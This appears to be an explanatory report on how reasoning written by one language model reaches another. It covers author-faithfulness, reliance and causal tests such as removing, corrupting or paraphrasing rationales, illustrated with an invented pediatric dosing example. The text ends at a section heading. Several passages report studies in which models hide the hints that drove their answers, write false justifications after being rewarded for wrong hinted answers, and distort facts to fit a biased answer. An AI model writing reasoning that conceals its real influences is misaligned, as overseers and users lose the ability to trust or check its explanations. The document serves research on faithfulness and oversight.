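# When one model writes the reasoning and another acts on it

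## How reasoning written by one model reaches another

AI systems increasingly divide a task between language models, so that one model writes out reasoning and another takes it in and answers or acts. A planning model may draft steps that a coding model then carries out, or a small model may have learned arithmetic from worked solutions that a larger one wrote. When the final answer is wrong, whether the written reasoning can explain it depends on how the text reached the answering model and what else that model could draw on.

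### Text, context and chain of thought

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Apart from some randomness in the picking, the result depends on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers learned in training, and its context, which is all the text it has to work from at that moment. The context includes instructions, the question, earlier messages and whatever the model has produced so far. A model keeps no memory between calls, so software built on Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, sends the earlier messages again with each exchange.

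A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes step by step before it answers. Each step joins the context and so influences what comes next. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* points out that these traces are ordinary text. Training has taught the model to write its working in a scratchpad before the answer, and special markers separate the two. In GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, a parser looks for the marker and routes the text after it into a separate stream.

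A chain of thought is ordinary text, so a program can paste one model's reasoning into another model's context. The second model will continue from it as it would from any other text. It receives only the words, without the first model's weights or the internal computation that produced them.

In this report, a rationale is any text that gives reasons or steps towards an answer, whoever wrote it. The author is the model that writes the rationale, and the answerer is the model that receives it and produces the answer or action. Research papers often call these two models the sender and the receiver.

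The running example is an invented case in which a nurse asks a system how much syrup to give a child. The child weighs 28 kg, the prescription is 15 mg of the drug per kilogram, and the syrup contains 20 mg per millilitre. The correct working is 28 × 15 = 420 mg, then 420 ÷ 20 = 21 mL. The model writing the rationale splits the multiplication into 28 × 10 = 280 and 28 × 5 = 140, but drops a carry when adding them and writes 320 mg. It then correctly divides 320 by 20, so the rationale ends with a dose of 16 mL. A second model receives the nurse's question and this rationale, and has to state the dose.

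### Who hands reasoning to whom

In the most familiar arrangement, a planner writes a plan and a worker executes it. For the syrup, the planner might write "multiply weight by dose per kilogram, then divide by the concentration" and leave the arithmetic to the worker.

A second arrangement saves money by having a strong model do the difficult reasoning and a cheaper model do the rest. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) describes systems in which several models add to one line of reasoning, with large models handling the hard derivations and small ones handling routine steps such as checking arithmetic. Anthropic sells a variant, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026), in which a cheaper "executor" model runs the whole task and consults a stronger "advisor" when it reaches a decision it cannot make. Anthropic presents this as the reverse of a common design, in which a large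 model splits up the work and delegates it to smaller ones.

Designers can also use factored decomposition, where they split a question into subquestions, have a model answer each one in a separate context, and combine the answers. In one example, OpenAI asks its GPT-6 Astra model to give each of two software releases to a separate subagent (another instance of a model, with its own task). Each subagent extracts the important changes from only its own release notes, and the main agent merges the two lists.

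*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) adds some related methods: judge models that score another model's reasoning, aggregators that combine several models' responses, and debates in which models revise their answers after reading each other's arguments. All of these pass reasoning at answering time, by placing it in the answering model's context.

Rationale distillation instead trains a student model on rationales that a teacher model wrote. The teacher's text changes the student's weights during training, and the teacher's rationales are not in the context when the nurse asks about the syrup. To find out what a rationale in the context did, an experimenter can delete it or change a number in it, run the answerer again and compare the answers. With distillation, the equivalent experiment requires training another student. A developer can also combine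 the two methods by using a distilled student as the worker for the model that taught it.

### What current products pass along

As of late 2026, commercial systems rarely pass the full chain of thought from one model to another in readable form. The leading developers encrypt raw reasoning, and each has its own rules about which models may receive it.

*Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, says that the service returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking blocks". If the developer asks for readable text, the block contains a summary written by a different model, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's software sends the block back with that copy still encrypted, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it and restore the full reasoning to the context. A person checking the system therefore reads the summary, while the model continuing the work reads the original.

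When a developer switches from one Claude model to another in mid-conversation, the earlier reasoning mostly survives a move to a stronger model but not a move to a weaker one. On Anthropic's own service, a switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 keeps the reasoning, and the opposite switch drops it. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5.2 can use reasoning that either of them wrote. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, dropping a reasoning block causes no error. The new model answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what the service removed. The same happens when one model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over. A stored conversation can therefore contain a long rationale in one turn and, in the next, an answer from a model that never had access to it.

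OpenAI lets models share reasoning only within a family. According to its guide to reasoning models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse each other's earlier reasoning, but no reasoning carries over between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Developers never get the reasoning text itself. Google attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to the output of its Gemini models. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a developer who brings a conversation from another model into Gemini 3 can enter a dummy signature to skip the signature check. Gemini then continues from the visible messages and tool calls, without the other model's hidden reasoning.

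Those rules apply when one conversation passes between models. In delegation, the author instead writes something specifically for the answerer. In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advisor receives the executor's full transcript, reasons about it, and returns advice. Anthropic discards the reasoning and forwards only the advice. Anthropic says an advisor typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per consultation, of which 400 to 700 are advice, so well over half of what the advisor writes never reaches the executor. The executor receives a rationale, but not the chain of thought that led the advisor to its view. If the advisor is Claude Opus 5.5, the developer cannot read the advice either, because Anthropic encrypts it. With the older Claude Opus 4.8, the advice arrives in plain text.

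In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, the main agent decides how much of its context to give each subagent. OpenAI encrypts the messages between them, and the mode does not support readable summaries of the reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that Codex, the company's coding tool, began encrypting the main agent's instructions to subagents in early June 2026, so developers saw an unreadable string where the task description used to be. OpenAI gave no reason. The Decoder guesses that the company wants to stop rivals from training on the text or to avoid storing plain text on its servers.

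In a commercial system, the supplied reasoning may exist only in a form that the model's developer can open. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders trying to work out why the system gave a certain answer. Researchers avoid this problem by using models whose weights are public. Aggarwal and colleagues paired four such models that wrote reasoning with seven that answered, and controlled every word that the answering models received.

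### What makes it a different model

"Another model" can mean three things, and people tend to slide between them.

In the plainest case, the author and the answerer have different weights, as when a Llama model from Meta continues from reasoning that a Gemma model from Google wrote. But they can also be the same weights in a fresh context. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* specifies that subagents share the model of the original request while each keeps its own context. Such a subagent differs from the main agent only in the text it has received and in the random sampling of its tokens. Finally, the author may be an earlier or later version of the answerer, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2. Usually only the developer knows how much two versions have in common. The product rules about which model may use which reasoning don't show how similar the models are.

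The distinction matters because of blind spots, which are errors that a model makes regularly and so also fails to catch. The dropped carry in the syrup calculation is probably an accident, and the same weights run again in a fresh context would quite likely get 420. But if some pattern in its training data had led the author to treat 15 mg per kilogram as a daily total and divide it by three, a second copy would tend to do the same. Its agreement would then add very little evidence. A model from another company is more likely to catch the mistake, though the two may have trained on much of the same text.

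Li and Goyal provide evidence that models with different weights can share a weakness. They took problems that a model could solve, cut off its reasoning partway, inserted a fragment of reasoning about an unrelated question, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Student models inherited their teacher's weakness at recovering, even when the researchers trained them only on reasoning that had led the teacher to correct answers. The study covers one weakness in open models of at most 32 billion weights, and it does not measure how often an author and an answerer overlook the same mistake. It is still a reason to be wary of treating a teacher and its student as two independent opinions.

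The tested model itself generated the inserted fragments, so the results are relevant to the fresh-context case. Across 15 models, the average recovery rate was 74.9% on mathematics problems that all of them could reliably solve alone, so a model can evidently fail to recover from text that its own weights produced.

### Two routes from question to answer

The answerer can arrive at a dose for the child by two routes. It can use the rationale the author wrote from the question, or it can calculate the dose directly from the weight, prescription and concentration in the question, perhaps with its own chain of thought. It can also mix the two, for example by accepting the author's method and redoing the arithmetic.

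An answerer that has the question in its context can always answer from the question alone, even when instructed to use the rationale. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their answerers both the question and the rationale and asked for the answer "using the logic provided". This instruction may encourage a model to use the rationale but cannot force it to.

Agreement between author and answerer is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the answerer used the rationale. If the author had added correctly and the answerer also said 21 mL, the answerer might have followed the rationale or ignored it. The author's slip makes the answer more informative. An answer of 16 mL very probably came from the rationale, because few models would make exactly that mistake independently, though a copy of the author might. The answerer could still have either worked through the steps or copied the figure from the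 last line. An answer of 21 mL shows that the answerer did not adopt the author's conclusion, but it might have either found and corrected the dropped carry or ignored the rationale.

How often an answerer is right without a rationale varies widely with the model and the task. Aggarwal and colleagues tested their answerers without rationales on questions that all four rationale-writing models had answered correctly. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, got 735 of 757 school science questions right, so a correct answer from it after reading a rationale provides almost no information about the rationale. Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, got only 40 of 833 arithmetic word problems right. When given rationales, it matched the rationale writer's answer on 96% of the full set of these problems, so it must have used something in the text, whether the steps or the final answer.

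An experimenter can block the direct route from question to answer by giving the answerer the rationale without the question, a design known as a bottleneck. How well this works depends on what the rationale contains. If it repeats the 28 kg, the 15 mg per kilogram and the 20 mg per millilitre, the answerer can redo the calculation from scratch.

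## Two kinds of faithfulness: to the author and to the answer

If a rationale ends in a dose of 16 mL and the answerer also reports 16 mL, most readers will assume the rationale is the reason for the answerer's dose. Whether it is depends on whether and how the answerer used the text. The rationale may accurately describe how its author reached 16 mL but not how the answerer did, or the reverse. Researchers use "faithful" in both senses, although the usual definition assumes a single model.

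### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Some systems, for instance, have a separate component trained to imitate human explanations. The text it produces tends to be convincing but may have nothing to do with the model's prediction.

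The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's process would already understand that process and would not need the explanation. A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions, but the highlights would never show what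 the model had used to make them.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find some mismatch. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is for a given task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the definition and the graded view.

### One text, two processes

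When the author and the answerer are different models, "the model's true reasoning process" could refer to either model's reasoning. Author-faithfulness is how closely a rationale reflects how its author reached its own conclusion. Reliance is how much the answerer's output causally depends on the rationale's content. A rationale's author-faithfulness is already fixed when the answerer receives it, and the answerer may then rely on the rationale heavily or not at all.

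*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, a working system with this split. REFLEX maps a language model's beliefs about statements related to a question. A logic solver then finds a consistent set among those beliefs and takes the answer from it. The paper calls the explanation faithful to the overall system's answer because the solver's output determines that answer. It makes no claim about the language model's internal reasoning. In one example, the language model accepted two statements and accepted that together they implied a third, but rejected the third.

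### Four cases with the same rationale

The faulty syrup rationale reads 280 + 140 = 320 mg, then 320 ÷ 20 = 16 mL. Its author could have produced it in two ways. The author may have worked through the sum and dropped the carry. Or the author's context may have included an old hospital record, which the answerer never received, showing that the child got 16 mL last year at a weight of about 21 kg. In that case, the author chose 16 mL because of the record, then wrote arithmetic that led to it without mentioning the record.

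The answerer, for its part, can take the dose from the rationale or calculate it from the question.

| | Answerer relies on the rationale | Answerer calculates from the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Author worked through the sum** | Dose: 16 mL. The rationale explains the author's figure and the dose. | Dose: 21 mL. The rationale explains the author's figure but not the dose. |
| **Author took 16 mL from the old record** | Dose: 16 mL. The rationale misdescribes the author but explains the dose. | Dose: 21 mL. The rationale explains neither. |

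The rationale is identical in all four cases, and we can tell from the dose which route the answerer took only because the rationale contains a mistake.

In the odd case, the author decides first and invents its reasons, and the answerer then depends on them completely. If someone corrects 320 to 420 and carries the correction through, this answerer's dose changes to 21 mL. The invented arithmetic therefore correctly explains the answer, even though it misrepresents how the author decided. An engineer who took it for the author's real reasoning would try to improve the author's addition, and the next child with an outdated record might still get last year's dose.

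Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the same pattern in an older kind of system, where a "selector" picks out words from a text and a "predictor" classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input. In a made-up example, the selector tends towards a negative verdict on a film review because the review mentions Iran, but passes on only the word "disappointed". The predictor's verdict then depends entirely on "disappointed", and the explanation omits the mention of Iran that led to it.

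Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether real selectors pass on more than the meaning of the words. They trained another network to guess a system's verdict using only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it scored 69% for one system, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that a selection can carry information about the verdict that a person reading the words would miss, though it doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions.

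### The missing premise

The inference from a supplied rationale to an explanation of the answer usually goes like this:

1. The answerer received the rationale.
2. The rationale supports the answer.
3. Therefore, the answerer gave that answer because of the rationale.

If the author and the answerer each work out 21 mL independently, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The first premise establishes only that the answerer could have used the text. The second is about whether the answer fits the text, and it would still be true if the answer had come from a calculator.

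This problem was known before current language models. *LIREx* (2020) describes a system for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and cites the objection that a classifier given a rationale may rely on the original data instead. *LIREx* tests this by removing the explanations from the input and, separately, removing everything else. Performance fell in both cases, but much further when the classifier had only the explanations. The system evidently used both sources, but an average over a test set can't show which one produced a particular answer.

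The argument needs the causal premise that, with the question unchanged, a rationale supporting a different answer would have led the answerer to a different answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) proposes a similar requirement for the statements in a justification, treating a statement as irrelevant if someone can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer.

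With that premise added, the conclusion is reasonable, though the premise is slightly too strict. An answerer might check each line of the rationale, adopt the correct lines and recalculate the wrong ones. It would take 21 mL from a correct rationale, but would also have reached 21 mL from a faulty one, so it would fail the test even though the rationale supplied its answer. Passing is therefore good evidence that an answerer relies on the rationale, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Getting either result requires an experiment on the answerer.

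Even the repaired argument covers only the answerer. To conclude that the rationale explains how the whole system came to recommend a dose, we must also assume that the rationale is author-faithful. There is much evidence on how safe that assumption is.

### What authors leave out

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the same model writes the reasoning and gives the answer. The experimenter adds something to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

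In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, with cues that favored a particular answer. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the cues pointed to wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

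In some of its explanations, Claude changed the facts to fit the answer. Asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence, Claude normally wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the answer to every example was (A), and (A) meant "implausible" for this question, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably referred to American football or golf.

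Turpin and colleagues see little reason to expect models to report their reasons accurately by default. Training does not directly reward accurate reports, and the human explanations that models learn from are often incomplete or mistaken. Training on people's ratings may even favour explanations that merely look good.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, did somewhat better. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test by Chen and colleagues of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers planted six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25%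 of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

In a further experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer. Anthropic notes that the questions were multiple-choice and too easy to require a written chain of thought, so models might have to write out more of their real reasoning on harder tasks.

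Later results are higher and vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 questions with similar hints to 12 open reasoning models. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints about unauthorized access, but only 35.5% of hints claiming that the model had previously chosen the same answer. The number of active weights explained very little of the difference between models.

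R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement explain the gap. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows that three ways of classifying the same cases give rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the research organisation Redwood Research, also failed to reproduce the original R1 results with a current judge model, but came close to the published disclosure rate with a judge from the earlier period. I would therefore put little weight on any single percentage, although all of these studies found omissions.

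All 30 models in Redwood's rerun, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still followed some hints, and all disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones. For the newest closed models, though, the judge had only summaries of the reasoning. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found an even larger difference on logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in under 2%.

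Whether a model discloses what influenced its answer can depend on where the information came from, which matters directly for systems that pass reasoning between models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, placed the same information about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state the decision to tailor it if the information had come from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. An author that looked up the child's old record would also get it through a tool call, although the study tested matters such as political preferences rather than doses.

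The second finding comes from a rough keyword search, in which Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Anthropic's advisor arrangement forwards the advice and discards the reasoning behind it. If advice resembles final answers in this respect, the executor receives the text less likely to mention what influenced the advisor.

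### When an omission is not a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of a model's computation, so failing to mention a hint doesn't show that the steps in the text are false. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly calls an unmentioned shortcut "a completeness failure". The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Barez and colleagues count completeness as a requirement for faithfulness, though they don't require the text to match every internal step.

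To test their view, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question. If a model leaves out the hint only because it is selective, some samples should mention it. With the Stanford professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90% for a small Gemma model, but under 50% for two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference in these three models. Selectivity therefore seems to explain some omissions, mostly those involving an openly stated opinion.

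Other evidence fits the idea of compression poorly. In Anthropic's experiments, the chains that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it. The Rooney explanation not only omitted a cause but also denied something about soccer that the same model otherwise accepted. Similarly, the syrup rationale would only be incomplete if the author had calculated correctly and failed to mention that an old record prompted it to double-check, but it is false if the author adjusted the sum to reach the record's figure.

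Other cases fall in between. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that unfaithful reasoning is often not purely an after-the-fact justification, and that models may omit information because mentioning it doesn't help with the task. Self-explanations can also be informative despite their gaps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped another model predict how the first would answer related questions.

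Zaman and Srivastava's last experiment comes close to the case of the invented dose. They compared two inputs, both containing the original question without any hint. One also contained the model's ordinary chain of thought, and the other a chain it had written after seeing the hint but which did not mention it. They measured the difference in the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = average of [p(question, chain written with hint) − p(question, ordinary chain)]

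With the professor hint, this effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. In effect, each author passed its reasoning to a copy of itself that never saw the hint, and the hint still influenced the copy's answer, though the reasoning never mentioned it. Some of the chains may have stated the answer outright, so the copy may not have followed the steps.

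## Reliance: how to test whether an answerer used the reasoning

An experimenter tests whether an answerer relied on a rationale by keeping the question fixed and replacing the rationale. The interpretation of the result depends on the replacement and on how well the answerer could have answered the question without a rationale.

### Separating the rationale's effect from the question's

Let Y(x, r) be the answerer's answer to question x when it also receives rationale r. The answerer relies on r, compared with another rationale r′, if Y(x, r) and Y(x, r′) differ. Because models pick their words partly at random, in practice an experimenter compares how often each answer comes up, or how probable it is, with each rationale. The result depends on the choice of r′. For example, an answerer may give the same dose for two wordings of the same working, but a different dose once the working contains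 an error.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured reliance with causal mediation analysis, a method for separating a cause's direct effect from the effect it has through something in between. They took a question x₀ with its rationale r₀, and a slightly different question x₁ with its own rationale r₁. They then mixed the pairs:

rationale effect = average of [Acc(Y(x₀, r₀)) − Acc(Y(x₀, r₁))]

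question effect = average of [Acc(Y(x₀, r₀)) − Acc(Y(x₁, r₀))]

Acc is 1 if the answer is correct for x₀ and 0 otherwise, and the average is over all test questions. Paul and colleagues call the question effect "direct" and the rationale effect "indirect", because in the second case the question influences the answer through the rationale.

In the syrup example, x₀ is the nurse's question about the 28 kg child, whose correct dose is 21 mL. Let x₁ be the same question about a 20 kg child, who needs 300 ÷ 20 = 15 mL. An answerer given the 28 kg question with the 20 kg rationale will answer 15 mL if it follows the rationale and 21 mL if it calculates from the question. Given the 20 kg question with the 28 kg rationale, it will answer 21 mL if it follows the rationale and 15 mL if it calculates from the question. An answerer that always follows the rationale therefore has a large rationale effect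 and no question effect, and one that ignores the rationale has the reverse. An answerer that gives a wrong answer whenever the question and rationale conflict will score high on both effects.

These formulas compare rates of correct answers, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a new rationale turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the measured effect is zero although twenty answers changed. Counting changed answers as well is safer.

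Zaman and Srivastava used probabilities instead of accuracy. They measured both the indirect effect of a hint and its direct effect, the latter by adding the hint to the question while keeping the ordinary chain of thought. The direct effect was generally larger when fake metadata stated the answer outright. When black squares marked the suggested option, more of the hint's influence came through the reasoning.

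### What each change to the text rules out

Several of the standard changes to the reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers collected 100 chains of thought per question, altered them, and recorded the effect on the answers. The same model wrote the reasoning and gave the answers.

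The crudest change is to remove the rationale. If the answer stays the same, the answerer did not need the rationale to reach it. In a test by Lanham and colleagues, removing the rationale changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning.

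Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison with three families of open models and doubted the conclusion. Some small models tend to pick the same letter whatever the options are, so their answers stay the same even when the reasoning is removed. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options and counting how often a model still chose the same letter. The corrected score closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The removal test therefore seems to measure largely whether a model can answer the question unaided.

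Truncating the reasoning shows where the answer becomes settled. Lanham and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. Their score is roughly the share of these answers that differed from the answer given after the full chain, averaged over the cuts. It was 0.44 on AQuA and 0.02 on the easiest science questions.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead tracked the probability of the final answer after each step, which also reveals shifts too small to change the answer. In models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the probability often jumped near the end of the reasoning. The paper suggests that these models needed the entire chain, but a last step that states the answer would cause the same jump. In some distilled models, reasoning that never mentioned a hint still raised the probability of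 the hinted answer, as it did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment.

Corrupting the rationale tests whether the answer depends on the rationale's content. Lanham and colleagues had a model rewrite one sentence of the rationale to include a mistake, then had the original model continue from there and answer. In one question, the model had to find 24% of 30%, and the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. When an answer changes with the error like this, the model can't have ignored the rationale. Scores ranged from 0.07 on the easiest science questions to 0.52 on AQuA. In a study released at the same time, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the truncation and corruption scores to assess reasoning split into subquestions.

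A rationale could also carry information in its punctuation or word choice that a human reader would miss, and paraphrasing would destroy such a code. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the rationales without seeing the question, so that it could not add help of its own. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a hidden code in the original model's reasoning.

Finally, the experimenter can swap in text that has nothing to do with the question. Extra text gives a model more computation before it answers, and that alone might help. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy over having no reasoning. Dots are an unusual thing for a model to read, however, so Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task. They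 compared the probability of the original answer before the change (p) and after it (p′):

score = (log p − log p′) ÷ −(log p + log p′)

The score is near 0 if the change makes no difference and approaches 1 as p′ falls towards 0. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.84. For paraphrasing, Liu and colleagues reverse the sign. Together, the three scores help distinguish several ways of using a rationale. The table gives the expected change in the probability of the original answer.

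| What the answerer uses | Rationale removed | Rationale paraphrased | Unrelated rationale swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the text | Falls | Stays | Falls |
| A code hidden in the wording | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Only the extra computation | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Nothing in the rationale | Stays | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to have each fault, for instance by teaching it to write about one puzzle while answering another. The relevant score detected each fault, although the paraphrasing signal weakened later in training on one of the three puzzles.

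Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Zaman and Srivastava replaced chains of thought with dots and, separately, trained models to forget individual steps. A small Gemma model reacted more to the dots and less to the forgetting than two Llama models did. Anyone who claims that an answerer "used" a rationale should therefore specify what the experimenter changed.

### Why a separate author helps

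In their corruption test, Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake in the reasoning, then had the same model write the rest of it and answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have ignored the reasoning when answering, or it might have corrected the mistake while writing the rest.

When a separate model writes the rationale, the experimenter can replace the finished text and run only the answerer, so the replacement can't affect the first model's work. The experimenter also knows exactly what the first model contributed, because all of it is in the text.

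Disagreements between the reasoning and the answerer's initial answer are probably also more common when a separate model writes the reasoning. A single model's reasoning often leads to the answer it would have given anyway. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-trained models changed their initial answer after reasoning in only 25% of cases. A weak answerer should disagree more often with a strong author's reasoning, and those disagreements show what effect the reasoning had on the final answer.

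Paul and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, although they present it as a study of chain of thought. They gave GPT-4's rationales to 12 models. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the rationale effect was usually much larger than the question effect. For ChatGPT, the rationale effect was 57.8 percentage points, compared with 16.6 for the question effect. For GPT-3.5-Instruct, the figures were 62.6 and 14.7. Llama-2-7B-Chat was an exception, at 1.4 and 36.7. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ChatGPT's rationale effect was 2.6 and its question effect was 13.6. Reliance evidently varies with the task as well as the model.

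Small effects need careful interpretation, however. On the third set of questions, about cause and effect, nearly all the effects were small, but Paul and colleagues note that many of the models were close to guessing. If a model gets few answers right, changing the rationale can make only those few wrong.

The replacement rationales could also look out of place. In one example, the question is whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, but the replacement rationale compares Poseidon with Neptune. An answerer that ignores the rationale because of the mismatch gets a low rationale effect, even though ignoring it is sensible.

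Paul and colleagues then tried to increase reliance through training. Their system, FRODO, has one small model that writes rationales and another that answers from them. The writer learns to prefer correct rationales to altered or irrelevant ones. The answerer learns to give the right answer after a correct rationale and the corresponding wrong answer after an altered one. Training also rewards it for giving the right answer a higher probability after the correct rationale than after the altered one.

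In 3-billion-parameter models, FRODO's rationale effect on StrategyQA was 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary training on rationales. A smaller version was also 4.1 points more accurate on average across four question sets.

More reliance isn't always better. An answerer trained in this way would be more likely to follow the faulty syrup rationale and answer 16 mL. The rationale would then correctly explain why the answerer chose that dose, but the child would get too little medicine.

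### An example with 100 questions

An answerer's agreement with the model that wrote the reasoning is weak evidence of reliance. An experimenter should therefore first collect the answerer's unaided answers, preferably over several runs because a model can change its answer by chance. The informative questions are those where the reasoning supports a different answer from the unaided one.

It is useful to test both rationales that contradict an answerer's wrong answer and rationales that contradict its right one. An answerer that switches from a wrong answer to a right one may have deferred to the author, or it may have checked the steps and found them sound. Rationales with wrong conclusions help to tell these apart, because an answerer that checks well should reject them.

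Suppose an answerer takes a 100-question test under four conditions, and every corrupted rationale leads to a wrong answer. The numbers are invented.

| What the answerer receives with the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No rationale | 60 |
| A sound rationale | 90 |
| A corrupted rationale | 45 |
| An unrelated rationale | 58 |

Sound rationales raise the answerer's score from 60 unaided to 90. The extra text is not the reason, because the answerer gets only 58 right with unrelated rationales, and the difference of two from the unaided score could easily be chance. The 32-point gap between unrelated and sound rationales is therefore due to relevant content, which may be the steps or just a stated answer.

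The fall from 60 to 45 shows that corrupted rationales do harm. The answerer wrongly answered at least 15 questions that it had got right alone. Distraction is an unlikely cause, since unrelated text did little damage.

The gap between 90 and 45 comes closest to the rationale effect, because the answerer has a relevant rationale both times and only its soundness differs. At least 45 answers changed, and as many as 65 could have, if all ten answers that were wrong with sound rationales became right with corrupted ones and 55 others went from right to wrong.

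The 45 right answers with corrupted rationales are harder to interpret, since they could come from ignoring the text or from repairing it.

Results for individual questions can show whether the answerer relies on rationales selectively, which the totals leave out. Suppose that, with sound rationales, the answerer gets 58 of the 60 questions it could do alone and 32 of the 40 it could not. With corrupted rationales, it gets 40 of the 60 and 5 of the 40. Sound rationales therefore corrected 80% of its wrong answers, while corrupted ones made it abandon only a third of its right answers. This answerer is selective, since one that simply deferred to the author would have lost nearly all of the 60. The experimenter should also check whether each new wrong answer matches the rationale's, because a different wrong answer may come from confusion.

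### An answerer that silently repairs the error

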